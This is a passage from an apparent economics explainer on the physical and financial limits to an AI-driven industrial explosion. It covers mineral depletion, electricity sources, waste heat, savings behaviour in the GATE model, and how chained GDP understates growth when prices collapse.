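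The flat share of income going to resources is some evidence that they aren't hard to replace, since otherwise the share should have risen as the economy grew. But it would also have stayed flat if technology that saves land and materials had kept pace with growth. When the economy grew a few percent a year, inventors had decades to find substitutes, whereas an economy that doubled every year would have a hundred times as many machines in less than seven years. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future but that assuming no drag at all is optimistic, so they use the case in between, with σ at 1.

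### Wages when land is scarce

Without a fixed input, more machines raise wages as long as machines and workers are imperfect substitutes. Land makes the condition stricter. In Trammell and Korinek's model, when only machines improve, wages rise only if

α > (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is now the elasticity between machines and workers. With land's share at 5%, α is 0.95 and wages rise if σ is below 20. With a 20% share, σ has to be below 5. A small land share therefore hurts workers only if machines are almost perfect copies of them.

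If machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, wages fall. Investors keep adding machines until the return on capital drops to what savers demand. As machines improve, each does more work for the same return, so a unit of work earns less, whether a person or a robot does it. If technology instead makes people and machines more productive at the same rate, wages stagnate in the long run while output keeps growing.

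### Three kinds of constraint

A growth model with a single land term can't distinguish between resources that limit growth in different ways. Land and incoming sunlight come in fixed amounts. Using them this year leaves just as much for next year, but they become scarcer relative to machines as the economy grows. Extraction depletes oil and rich ores, so their cost depends on how much people have already extracted and would keep rising even if the economy stopped growing. Power plants are capital, so an economy can increase its electricity supply by building more of them. Switching to a kind of power plant that needs more capital lowers the maximum growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep falling as the economy expands.

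### Poorer ores

*The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how much depletion matters by raising the capital that mines need per dollar of output and recalculating the maximum growth rate. It starts from Binder's figure of 0.79 a year, which assumes that factories run round the clock and includes the cost of robots and computing.

| Capital needed in mining | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
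| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26, so only the 20-fold increase brings growth below it. Oil and gas account for most of the slowdown because they use far more capital than any other kind of mining.

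Binder estimates realistic multipliers metal by metal. Copper is the most constraining of the metals used in bulk. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines takes about as much copper as people have mined in all of history, roughly 800 million tonnes. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content doubles the rock that must be processed for each tonne of copper, so Binder assumes that capital per tonne of copper rises in inverse proportion to the grade. The worst ore in use would contain 0.37% copper if the economy were twice its current size, 0.25% at five times and 0.15% at ten times, which multiplies the capital needed per tonne by 1.4, 2.0 and 3.3. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of separate grains of ore, and the energy needed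 to extract them may jump a hundredfold or more.

Binder finds that multipliers of two to three for copper and similar metals, and about 1.5 for iron and other ores, reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year. But this result covers little more than three doublings. Expanding today's capital stock tenfold would require another 7 billion tonnes of copper, which exceeds his estimate of 5–6 billion tonnes for all copper resources, including undiscovered ones. An economy growing at 0.79 a year would expand tenfold in about three years.

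Substitutes would then have to meet much of the demand for scarce materials. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium ore is plentiful, but smelting each tonne of metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so this substitution partly replaces a shortage of ore with a need for more power plants. Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Heat-resistant magnets use dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted. Magnets without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy.

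*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes, more optimistically, that material shortages are unlikely to be a very tight limit. It estimates that a maximum build-out of solar power, about 175 times today's energy use, would need 20 billion tons of copper. That is more than three times Binder's total for copper resources, so the conclusion depends on much better mining or on substitutes.

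### How far oil would go

Oil needs a different calculation because people burn most of it. According to Binder, the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover another 1,500 billion. He attributes about a third of past extraction, roughly 500 billion barrels, to building the capital that exists today.

Binder writes that a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust the remaining oil. It would require three more capital stocks of the present size, which at 500 billion barrels each would take all the oil that is left. The economy would also burn oil for transport and heat as it grew. Binder puts the total for one doubling at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and at that rate the oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size. Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size. Coal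 would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

### Running everything on electricity

Binder therefore also models an economy without fossil fuels. He takes published cost estimates for each type of power plant and breaks them down into goods in the input-output tables, such as electronics for solar panels and metals for wind towers. He then removes fossil fuels from every industry's inputs and adds one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total demand for electricity rises by 42%. Solving for the maximum growth rate again gives:

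| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

At 2030 costs, the economy would double every 1.4 years with nuclear power and every 1.5 years with solar and batteries, compared with 0.9 years on today's fuels. The fossil-fuel economy would lose much of this advantage if depleting wells made oil and gas five times as capital-intensive, which would reduce its growth rate to 0.58 per year.

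The solar figures are probably too favourable. Four hours of storage don't last through the night, and factories that stop at night lose much of the benefit they would get from running round the clock. Binder also leaves out new transmission lines and backup plants. The three-to-one ratio of fuel to electricity is reasonable for engines, but a furnace needs roughly as much heat from electricity as it got from fuel.

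In his summary of all the constraints, Binder doubles the capital that mining needs to account for both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels. This gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year, or 0.59 after construction delays. His own results for nuclear power and for solar with batteries are much lower. Solar with batteries gives 0.45, which the same delays would reduce to about 0.40, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Growth would still be explosive, but the doubling time would be about half a year longer than in his summary.

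Such an economy would have to double its power supply every 1.7 years, whereas world energy use has grown by about 2% a year in the industrial era, doubling every 35 years. The obstacles today are largely the long waits for transformers and large construction projects described earlier. If all new equipment and buildings took two years to enter service, the delay formula from the section on the transition would give about 0.27 instead of 0.45, barely above the threshold for explosive growth. Delays in expanding the grid would therefore slow growth more than poorer copper ores would during the economy's first few doublings.

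### How much room is left?

Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether land or energy would stop growth before it reached 30% a year. About 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which leaves room for a roughly 70-fold expansion. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched incoming sunlight. Their energy estimate is cautious, since Trammell and Korinek put the sunlight reaching the surface at more than 5,000 times energy use.

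Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that even if every unit of output always needed the same amount of land and energy, these limits would allow explosive growth as long as full automation took 20 years or less. The limits would also make this growth short-lived. A 70-fold expansion takes 16 years at 30% a year, and about six years if output doubles annually.

They also made a rougher estimate from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era and has met one major new bottleneck, slow population growth. On that record, they put the chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold at about 40%. They think the true chance that fixed inputs block explosive growth is well below that, partly because research can compensate. With the usual estimate for research in the whole economy, growth can accelerate as long as the exponent on everything the economy can accumulate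 is above 0.68. Land and other fixed inputs could receive up to 32% of income without preventing this, far more than they receive today. But this assumes their share stays constant, which it wouldn't if they were hard to replace.

Forethought estimates the largest possible number of robots from energy alone. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5% of it powered humanoid robots that each used 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 10^14 of them, which is where the billionfold expansion in Forethought's learning-curve estimate ends. That would be one robot for every square metre of habitable land, so space could run short before energy unless the robots worked in tall buildings or at sea. Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1,000 watts, which would lower the maximum to 10^13. Neither figure includes the energy needed to build the robots and their factories.

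Forethought doesn't expect raw materials to be the limit, because people have always got around shortages through efficiency, substitutes and better mining. The human body also shows that a capable worker can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This is good evidence about what is possible in the long run, but not much evidence about how quickly engineers could redesign machines that now need copper and rare earths.

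### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the present amount at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from human-made greenhouse gases. Their simple energy balance, with typical values for the Earth, gives

warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight the planet absorbs and 288 is its average temperature in kelvin. The table applies this to nuclear, fusion or fossil energy, leaving greenhouse gases aside.

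| Energy use compared with today | Warming | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 1.2 °C | 6.6 |
| 500× | 6 °C | 9.0 |
| 1,000× | 11 °C | 10.0 |
| 10,000× | 81 °C | 13.3 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6 °C of rapid warming could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and other mammals. Accepting a hotter planet would allow little extra growth, because even the boiling point of water, which *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses as the limit, is only about three doublings beyond 12 °C.

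Faster growth reaches the same limit sooner. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) calculates that warming from waste heat would reach 12 °C by 2370 if energy use grew by 2% a year and by about 2120 if it grew by 7%. If energy use doubled every year, warming would reach 12 °C in about a decade.

Solar power can heat the planet less, because panels mostly collect sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, black panels that turn all sunlight into power add 0.3 units of heat per unit of energy. Panels that convert 20% of the light would add 1.5 units under the same assumptions. Solar power is also limited to the sunlight that reaches the Earth, unless people collect more in space.

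These limits on energy use constrain output only to the extent that output requires energy. In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) extrapolate the historical link between energy use and GDP. They find that GDP growth of 2% a year would reach a warming limit of 7 °C, including greenhouse warming, within a few centuries at best. An economy that came to produce more value per unit of energy could grow further, but growth through robots building factories uses a lot of energy.

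### Climate damage along the way

Greenhouse warming could cause harm much earlier. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In the resulting model, DICE-AI, AI raises productivity, shifts income from labour to capital, and helps people cut emissions and adapt to warming, but its data centres emit more carbon per dollar of capital than other equipment.

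They compare a modest future, in which output per person grows at about 2.1% a year, with one that resembles a new industrial revolution, in which growth rises to 4.1% by 2100. If climate policy stays weak:

| Result in 2100 | Without AI | Modest AI | Industrial-revolution AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions (billion tonnes of CO2) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Extra warming from AI | – | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |

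Over the whole period studied, climate costs offset about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest scenario and a quarter in the faster one. With the best possible carbon tax, these shares fall to about 4% and 1%. Climate policy also makes it worth investing more in AI, because AI yields more in an economy with less climate damage.

The study suggests that faster growth without climate policy would bring more warming, and that policy could avoid most of the loss. It can't test an industrial explosion, because its fastest growth is far below 30% a year and it has no separate energy industry that could run short or switch fuels. It also assumes that emissions per unit of capital fall on a fixed yearly schedule, so an economy that went through a century of ordinary growth in five years would get only five years of that decline. Extending the study's model to explosive growth would therefore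 require modelling how quickly clean power plants could replace dirty ones.

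## Savings and investment

Land, minerals and energy limit how fast an automated economy could grow. How close it comes to those limits depends on how much of its output people invest. Many of the calculations so far used a fixed savings rate, so people save the same share of output whether machines earn 5% a year or 500%. Binder's maximum growth rate assumes that people reinvest everything. Economists usually let the savings rate vary with returns instead.

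### The investment rule

Suppose a saver gives up a dollar of consumption and invests it at 59% a year, compounded continuously. After a year, it becomes $1.80. The saver is impatient and values anything a year away about 10% less, which reduces this to $1.63. The saver will also be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less. How much less depends on the saver's reluctance to shift consumption over time. With a reluctance of 1.5, doubling consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^1.5, or 2.8. The saver keeps investing more until next year's $1.63 is worth only as much as a dollar today. This happens when consumption grows by 39% over the year, since 1.39^1.5 = 1.63.

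With continuous rates, the rule is

growth = (return on capital − impatience) / reluctance

and the example gives (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or about 33% a year, a doubling time of 2.1 years. Investors would reinvest about 55% of net output (0.33/0.59) and consume the rest.

The 59% is Binder's maximum growth rate after he allows for costlier mining and construction delays. In a fully automated economy it is also the return on capital, because owners pay no wages and so keep everything the machines produce. Without those allowances, the table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives rates of 56% at current hours and 79% round the clock. Applying the rule to these rates gives growth of 31% and 46%.

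The next table keeps the return at 59% and varies the preferences.

| Growth per year | Reluctance 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience 5% | 54% | 36% | 18% | 9% |
| Impatience 10% | 49% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

At such a high return, whether growth is explosive (above a continuous rate of 26%) depends mostly on reluctance, and impatience makes little difference. With impatience at 10%, growth is explosive only if reluctance is below about 1.9. Reluctance also limits saving. Investors with a reluctance of 1.5 never reinvest more than two thirds of net output, however high the return, because they expect to be so rich later.

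*GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, sets impatience at 5% and reluctance at 1.45, and allows reluctance to range from 1 to 6. It cites a review of published estimates whose average for the United States corresponds to a reluctance of about 1.7. Those estimates describe people who expected ordinary growth, so they may not apply to people who expect their income to double every two years.

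### How GATE works

The investment rule describes an economy that machines already run. GATE applies the same kind of preferences to earlier years, when investors still have to decide how much to spend on automation. A planner acts for a representative household, an average consumer who stands for everyone. Each year the planner divides world output, which starts at about $110 trillion, among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and data centres, chip research, and software research. The planner also decides how to split computing power between training new AI systems and running existing ones.

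Investment first turns into "effective compute", which is the number of operations the chips perform times the efficiency of the software. Better software improves every chip at once, whereas better designs improve only new chips. About 30% of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year. Progress follows the research equation from the section on automated research, with spending as the input and λ at 0.14, so doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%.

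More computing power then lets AI automate more tasks. In Epoch AI's default settings, AI begins to take over new tasks once the largest training run reaches about 10^30.5 operations, compared with about 5 × 10^25 for the largest run at the start of 2025. Each further tenfold increase automates another sixth of the tasks that people still had at the start, so AI can do every task at about 10^36.5. Extra computing power for running a system can replace some training, up to a limit where 100,000 times as much has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger.

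The number of digital workers depends on how much computing each task needs. Each worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest, about 30 times the figure Binder uses for the human brain. GATE starts with 10^28 operations a year, so the planner could run 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI were capable of it.

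Finally, human and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that people still do limit output. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones without delay or cost. Higher output gives the planner more to invest in the next round.

GATE makes rapid expansion expensive, especially for chips. Its formulas for these adjustment costs give:

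| Capacity added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost of a dollar's worth of ordinary capital | Cost of a dollar's worth of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10 |
| 200% | $2.00 | $39 |

These costs replace construction delays, since new equipment starts working at once. When chip production is already expanding very fast, spending ten times as much buys less than twice as many new chips.

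By default, the planner has perfect foresight and knows exactly how much computing power each task will require. A computer starts with a trial plan covering about 160 years and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the household's lifetime satisfaction.

### The $25 trillion investment

In the default run of Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), the planner immediately invests 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. AI adds little to output at first, but the planner invests early because it foresees how valuable full automation will be. Even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades.

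Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth exceeds 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when it has automated 50–70%. The growth at 30% automation comes mainly from AI taking over more tasks every year, and it would fade if automation stopped there. Even if AI did 30% of tasks without limit and everyone worked on the rest, GATE's formula would allow at most about 2.5 times as much effective labour as with no automation. After full automation, growth levels off because GATE holds all technology outside AI constant.

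Potlogea and Ho put the best AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The GATE paper estimates that the world saves about 27% of its output for all purposes, so the planner would spend nearly that much on AI alone. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated labour could capture much of that. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion would pay off if it brought automation forward by six months. If automation were 20 years away and investors discounted the gain at 5% a year, the spending would have to bring automation forward by about 16 months.

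This reasoning suits a private investor better than a planner, because wages that shift from workers to the owners of AI are a gain for the owners but not for the world as a whole. The planner benefits only from the extra output, which in GATE comes from a much larger workforce.

Actual spending is far lower. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. GATE's optimum for 2025 is about 60 times what the four companies spent that year and 34 times what they planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of their spending is unrelated to AI, other companies also invest, and GATE's figure includes research, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

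One possible reason is that AI companies can't capture all the benefits of their research because competitors copy it. Potlogea and Ho tested this with an "R&D wedge" of 10, which barely changed the investment for 2025. But this test is weaker than it sounds, because although the planner treats each dollar of research as if it were ten cents, λ is only 0.14, so the expected rate of progress falls by only about 28%. The wedge also leaves the returns on chips and data centres unchanged.

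Investors may also doubt that full automation is possible. When Potlogea and Ho added a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, optimal investment fell to about 15% of world output, still more than 20 times the 2026 plans. This is fairly mild doubt, because the planner in the model still gives full automation even odds and knows how much computing power it would take. Real investors may think full automation much less likely, or may not know how much computing power it requires.

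Another possible explanation is that the model is wrong. Epoch AI calls the immediate jump in investment to 20% of output unrealistic, and notes that GATE lets AI replace all human labour without robots or other equipment. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits. They can't identify the main cause, but they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI development might do.

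The investment plan in GATE's default run seems to be weak evidence, because the same run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If that growth figure is wrong, the investment plan that produces it is probably wrong too. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on its assumptions and doesn't offer them as its own forecasts.

### Binder's range of savings rates

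Binder tries different savings rates in his 71-industry model instead of calculating the best one, because he sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in an economy that is changing so quickly. The table shows how long the output of utilities takes to grow if machines run round the clock and consumption never falls below today's level.

| Largest share of output invested | 2×, no construction delay | 4×, no delay | 2×, six-month delay | 4×, six-month delay |
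|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 6.6 years | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |

With a saving rate of 20% and no delays, the first doubling still takes less than six years. The saving rate makes little difference at first because machine makers and builders can't expand fast enough to use much more money, and raising it above about 70% has no effect. The rate matters more later. Without delays, limiting investment to 30% makes the first doubling take about 60% longer and the second twice as long (2.8 years instead of 1.4).

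In another version, consumption grows at a constant rate after the first year. Even rapid consumption growth lengthens the first doubling only from 2.4 to 3.2 years. If consumption never grew, the economy would be investing more than 60% of its output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth, which Binder doesn't expect any real economy to do. An economy with a savings rate of 60–80% overtakes a low-saving one in consumption within a few years.

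### Rivalry

Binder expects a military build-up or a race between powers to push savings rates up, because a country that invests more could quickly outgrow its rivals. If two countries start at equal size and both earn 59% on their capital, but one reinvests 30% of its net output and the other 55%, the second economy will be about twice as large after five years and more than four times as large after ten. If capital earned 5%, the second economy would be only about 13% larger after ten years. Similarly, firms that pay out their profits would fall behind competitors that reinvest them.

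In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that competition makes it hard to keep growth low. If one country holds back while others keep growing, its restraint achieves little and becomes more dangerous every year.

But rivalry raises investment only if the rivals look far enough ahead. A government that fears an attack next year would build weapons now, and weapons can't be used to build more factories. Rivals could also agree to limit growth, although each would have to trust the other not to build robot factories in secret.

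### Whose savings?

The representative household owns a fixed share of everything. In reality, a small minority might own most of the machines. If labour's share of income fell as low as Trammell and Korinek expect after full automation, the savings rate would depend mostly on how much the owners of capital saved. People who lived on wages would have less to save, and might have to sell whatever they owned.

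Unequal ownership would probably raise the savings rate over time. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, earn 59% a year on it and have an impatience of 10%, but one has a reluctance of 1 and the other has a reluctance of 1.5. Their wealth grows at 49% and 33% a year, so after ten years the first owner is about five times as rich as the second. The economy's savings rate drifts towards that of its keenest savers, even if nobody's preferences change. Taxing the owners and giving the money to people who spend more of it would slow this drift, but investors who expected such a tax might invest less from the start.

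Competition could also reduce the return on research. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell describes models in the tradition of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which innovators invest only if they expect a temporary monopoly. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an AI model that earns $10 billion a year until a rival releases a better one. The company doubles its money if its lead lasts two years, but loses half of it if the lead lasts six months. If progress became four times as fast, yearly profits would have to be four times as high to justify the same spending. Trammell sees signs of this problem among today's AI companies, whose customers quickly switch to a better model, but he thinks a shortage of researchers matters more.

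Robot factories are less exposed to this problem than research is. After a competitor opens a better factory, an existing one can still build as many robots as before, although its owner may earn less from selling them.

Investors would also save less if they thought they might not live to spend the money. In the rule, a constant yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone has the same effect as extra impatience. A risk of 10% a year would lower growth in the main example from 33% to 26%, which is at the threshold for explosive growth. At today's returns, investors facing the same risk would have hardly any reason to save.

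If investment in AI itself causes the risk, individual investors have little reason to hold back, because their own spending hardly changes the danger. A planner would take the danger into account. Trammell says that as people get richer, they should become willing to give up more consumption for safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. But he warns that extremely desirable new goods, such as pills that stop ageing, could have the opposite effect. These goods would also make people more willing to shift consumption to the future, which would raise saving.

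### What interest rates can tell us

The investment rule also works in reverse:

interest rate = impatience + reluctance × expected growth

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to lend at 3%, and would rather borrow against their future wealth to spend more now. If investors were confident that explosive growth was coming, long-term interest rates should therefore rise before it arrived. The GATE model can't be checked against this evidence because it has no interest rates or other prices. Its developers would like to build a version with markets, partly because prices reflect expectations and could help test the model early.

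Interest rates are much weaker evidence about smaller probabilities. Suppose lenders see a 20% chance that within 30 years they will be either enormously rich or dead. In either case, repayment of a 30-year bond would be worth almost nothing to them, so they would pay about 20% less for the bond today. Spread over 30 years, this discount raises the annual interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points and a 90% chance by 7.7.

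A rate of 2% or 3% above inflation would therefore be hard to reconcile with near-certainty about either outcome, but it would be consistent with a 20% chance of one. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily move rates by 0.7 points and hide the effect. Lenders who expected AI to make its owners rich while their own wages fell would save more, which would push interest rates down, so low rates don't show that lenders expect AI to fail.

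## What output means when prices collapse

The investors in the last section traded consumption today for consumption later, as if both were amounts of the same good. Most growth models allow this because they contain only one good. A real economy produces millions of goods, and an industrial explosion would increase the output of some enormously while others hardly grew. Whether such an economy grew by 1% or 100% in a year would then depend on how statisticians add the goods together.

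### How statisticians calculate real GDP

Real GDP tracks the quantity of goods and services and leaves out changes in the general level of prices. Nobody can add tonnes of steel to haircuts, so statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending:

real GDP growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, making 1% more of it adds 0.2% to GDP. Spending shares change over time, so the weights used to calculate growth have to change too. *Estimating Methods*, a handbook from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), explains how the agency updates them. The agency calculates each year's growth twice, once with the previous year's prices and once with the current year's, and takes the geometric mean. It then multiplies the yearly results together, which economists call chaining.

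### A thousand times as many robots

In an illustrative economy, people buy only robots and human services, such as childcare and live music, and at first spend half their money on each. The number of robots then doubles every year for ten years, to 1,024 times the original, while the amount of human services stays the same.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Each doubling of the robots then cuts their price, relative to services, to a quarter. After ten years a robot costs about a millionth of what it did, and robots' share of spending has fallen from 50% to 0.1%. The growth of this economy depends almost entirely on the weights:

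| Weights | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First-year prices | 512.5 | 87% |
| Last-year prices | 1.001 | 0.01% |
| Updated every year | 2.12 | 7.8% |
| Updated continuously | 2.00 | 7.2% |

At first-year prices, every new robot counts as much as one did when robots were scarce. A thousand robots count for almost nothing at final-year prices, because by then they are nearly free. Updating the prices continuously gives the right answer for people with these tastes, who end up as well off as they would be with twice as many robots and twice as many services as they had at the start.

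Yearly updating comes close to this only because it covers every stage of the economy's change. Applying the same averaging to the first and last years alone would give a 23-fold increase.

The yearly figures show how an industrial explosion could fade from the statistics while it was still going on:

| Year | Growth in robots | Robots' share of spending at the end | GDP growth, weights updated yearly |
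|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 34% |
| 2 | 100% | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 100% | 11% | 13% |
| 5 | 100% | 3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Growth is explosive only in the first year. By the fifth it looks almost ordinary, for the same reason as in Baumol's cost disease.

The example covers only what households buy, but GDP also includes the machines that firms buy. Suppose half of all spending goes on machines whose number doubles and whose price halves every year, and consumption doesn't grow. Growth measured by the official method would be 41% a year. GDP can therefore grow explosively without any rise in consumption, as long as investors keep spending a large share of income on machines.

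### American growth at old prices

Something similar happened on a smaller scale with computers. Until 1996, the US calculated real GDP with the prices of a fixed year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (NIPA stands for the US national accounts), recalculated growth for 1998 with the prices of different years:

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
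| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, 1998 would count as a year of explosive growth, because computing power was so expensive in 1970 that the computers of 1998 would have had an enormous value. With updated price weights, the economy grew by 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998.

Fixed prices can also make steady growth look superexponential. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, a 2002 Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes an economy that makes 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. If the two start with equal shares of spending, growth measured at first-year prices begins at 5% and climbs towards 10%, even though neither industry's growth rate changes.

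Chaining avoids both problems, but chained components don't sum to chained GDP. Whelan warns against subtracting real computer output from real GDP to find the growth of everything else, a method that gave a misleading 2.1% a year for 1996 to 1998. In the robot example, after ten years, robots valued at first-year prices would be about 240 times as large as the chained GDP that includes them, so subtracting them would make the rest of output negative.

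### Trammell's objection to GDP as a measure of progress

Chaining works in the robot example because everyone has the same tastes and those tastes don't change with income. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that without these conditions, GDP has no necessary connection with how well off people are. The second condition, called homothetic preferences, means that anyone who prefers one basket of goods to another would still prefer it if both baskets were ten times as large, so rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. In reality, billionaires spend a much smaller share of their spending on food than people who are starving.

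In one of his examples, an economy makes only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Each extra unit of food or music adds less satisfaction than the one before, and there is a limit to how much satisfaction either can provide. Performances grow by only 1% a year, so they stay relatively scarce and take up a growing share of people's spending. When they account for half of spending, GDP grows by 3% a year. When they account for nine tenths, it grows by 1.4%, and in the end it grows by only 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without the quartet, and music as well, but GDP is lower than it would have been.

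If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. People would then have the same goods as in a world that never had quartets, but recorded GDP would be lower. Recorded GDP therefore depends on the path the economy took as well as on what it now produces.

Better data would not solve the string quartet problem, because the example already assumes perfect data on every quantity and price. This makes it different from the usual complaint that GDP leaves things out. For example, Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. Better data could close that gap, and surveys could put a value on free software or home cooking.

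Trammell offers two reasons why a greater variety of goods could lower growth, though it may seem contrived for the newer good to grow more slowly when chips have improved so fast. Researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and producers of a new good start with small quantities, which may give them less chance to learn how to make it cheaply. AI could therefore invent so many new goods that people became much better off while GDP grew more slowly.

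He doesn't try to estimate how often this would happen, because that would require agreed probabilities for every possible path of technology. His examples prove that GDP and prosperity can diverge, but are much weaker evidence that they usually will.

### What GDP still measures well

Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity in three kinds of comparison. At any given time, countries with a higher GDP are generally more prosperous. Within a country, years with a higher GDP are generally better than nearby years with a lower one, such as recession years. Over the long run, GDP and prosperity have risen together.

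All three can hold even in a world where inventing more goods always lowers growth. Richer countries can still afford more of whatever goods exist at the time, and every country gets richer as technology improves. But the comparison fails between two possible futures, such as a 2046 with many new kinds of goods and a 2046 with few. Forecasts of AI's effects on growth often compare futures in this way.

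Trammell still takes very fast GDP growth seriously. An octopus population can grow about 250,000-fold in a year, and he treats this as a lower bound on how fast robots could ultimately reproduce. If people's tastes were homothetic, GDP in a fully automated economy could grow about that fast, which is a million or more times as fast as today.

But he gives about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Among his candidates are natural beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch. He also sees a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate even if machines can make everything. Together these give

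1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

so his median forecast is a peak of about ten times today's rate. With growth now at 2–3% a year, that is 20–30%, close to the threshold for explosive growth. He is very uncertain about these figures, and his range for a fully automated economy spans many orders of magnitude.

Some of these limits exist only because people choose to spend money on scarce things. Trammell notes that a government could make GDP growth explode again by banning paid human work and the rental of beaches and artefacts. The slow-growing goods would drop out of the average, although people would be worse off. In the robot example, banning human services after ten years would raise measured growth from 0.1% a year to 100% once the services had gone.

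### Counting physical output instead

Binder avoids GDP because he expects an industrial explosion to disrupt the prices needed to calculate it. He also thinks physical output matters more for military power, employment and material abundance, which depend on how much an economy builds rather than on prices.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* combines products into industries and measures each industry in dollars, because there are far too many products to track each in its own physical unit, such as tonnes of steel or kilowatt-hours of electricity. A dollar of steel means the amount of steel that a dollar bought in 2017. The paper warns against taking the industries' dollar shares in its fastest-growing economy too literally, because relative prices would change. The ratio of each industry's share to its share today is more informative.

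The choice of weights doesn't affect his maximum growth rate. Every industry grows at the same rate, so any weighted average gives that rate, as long as the economy keeps making the same things.

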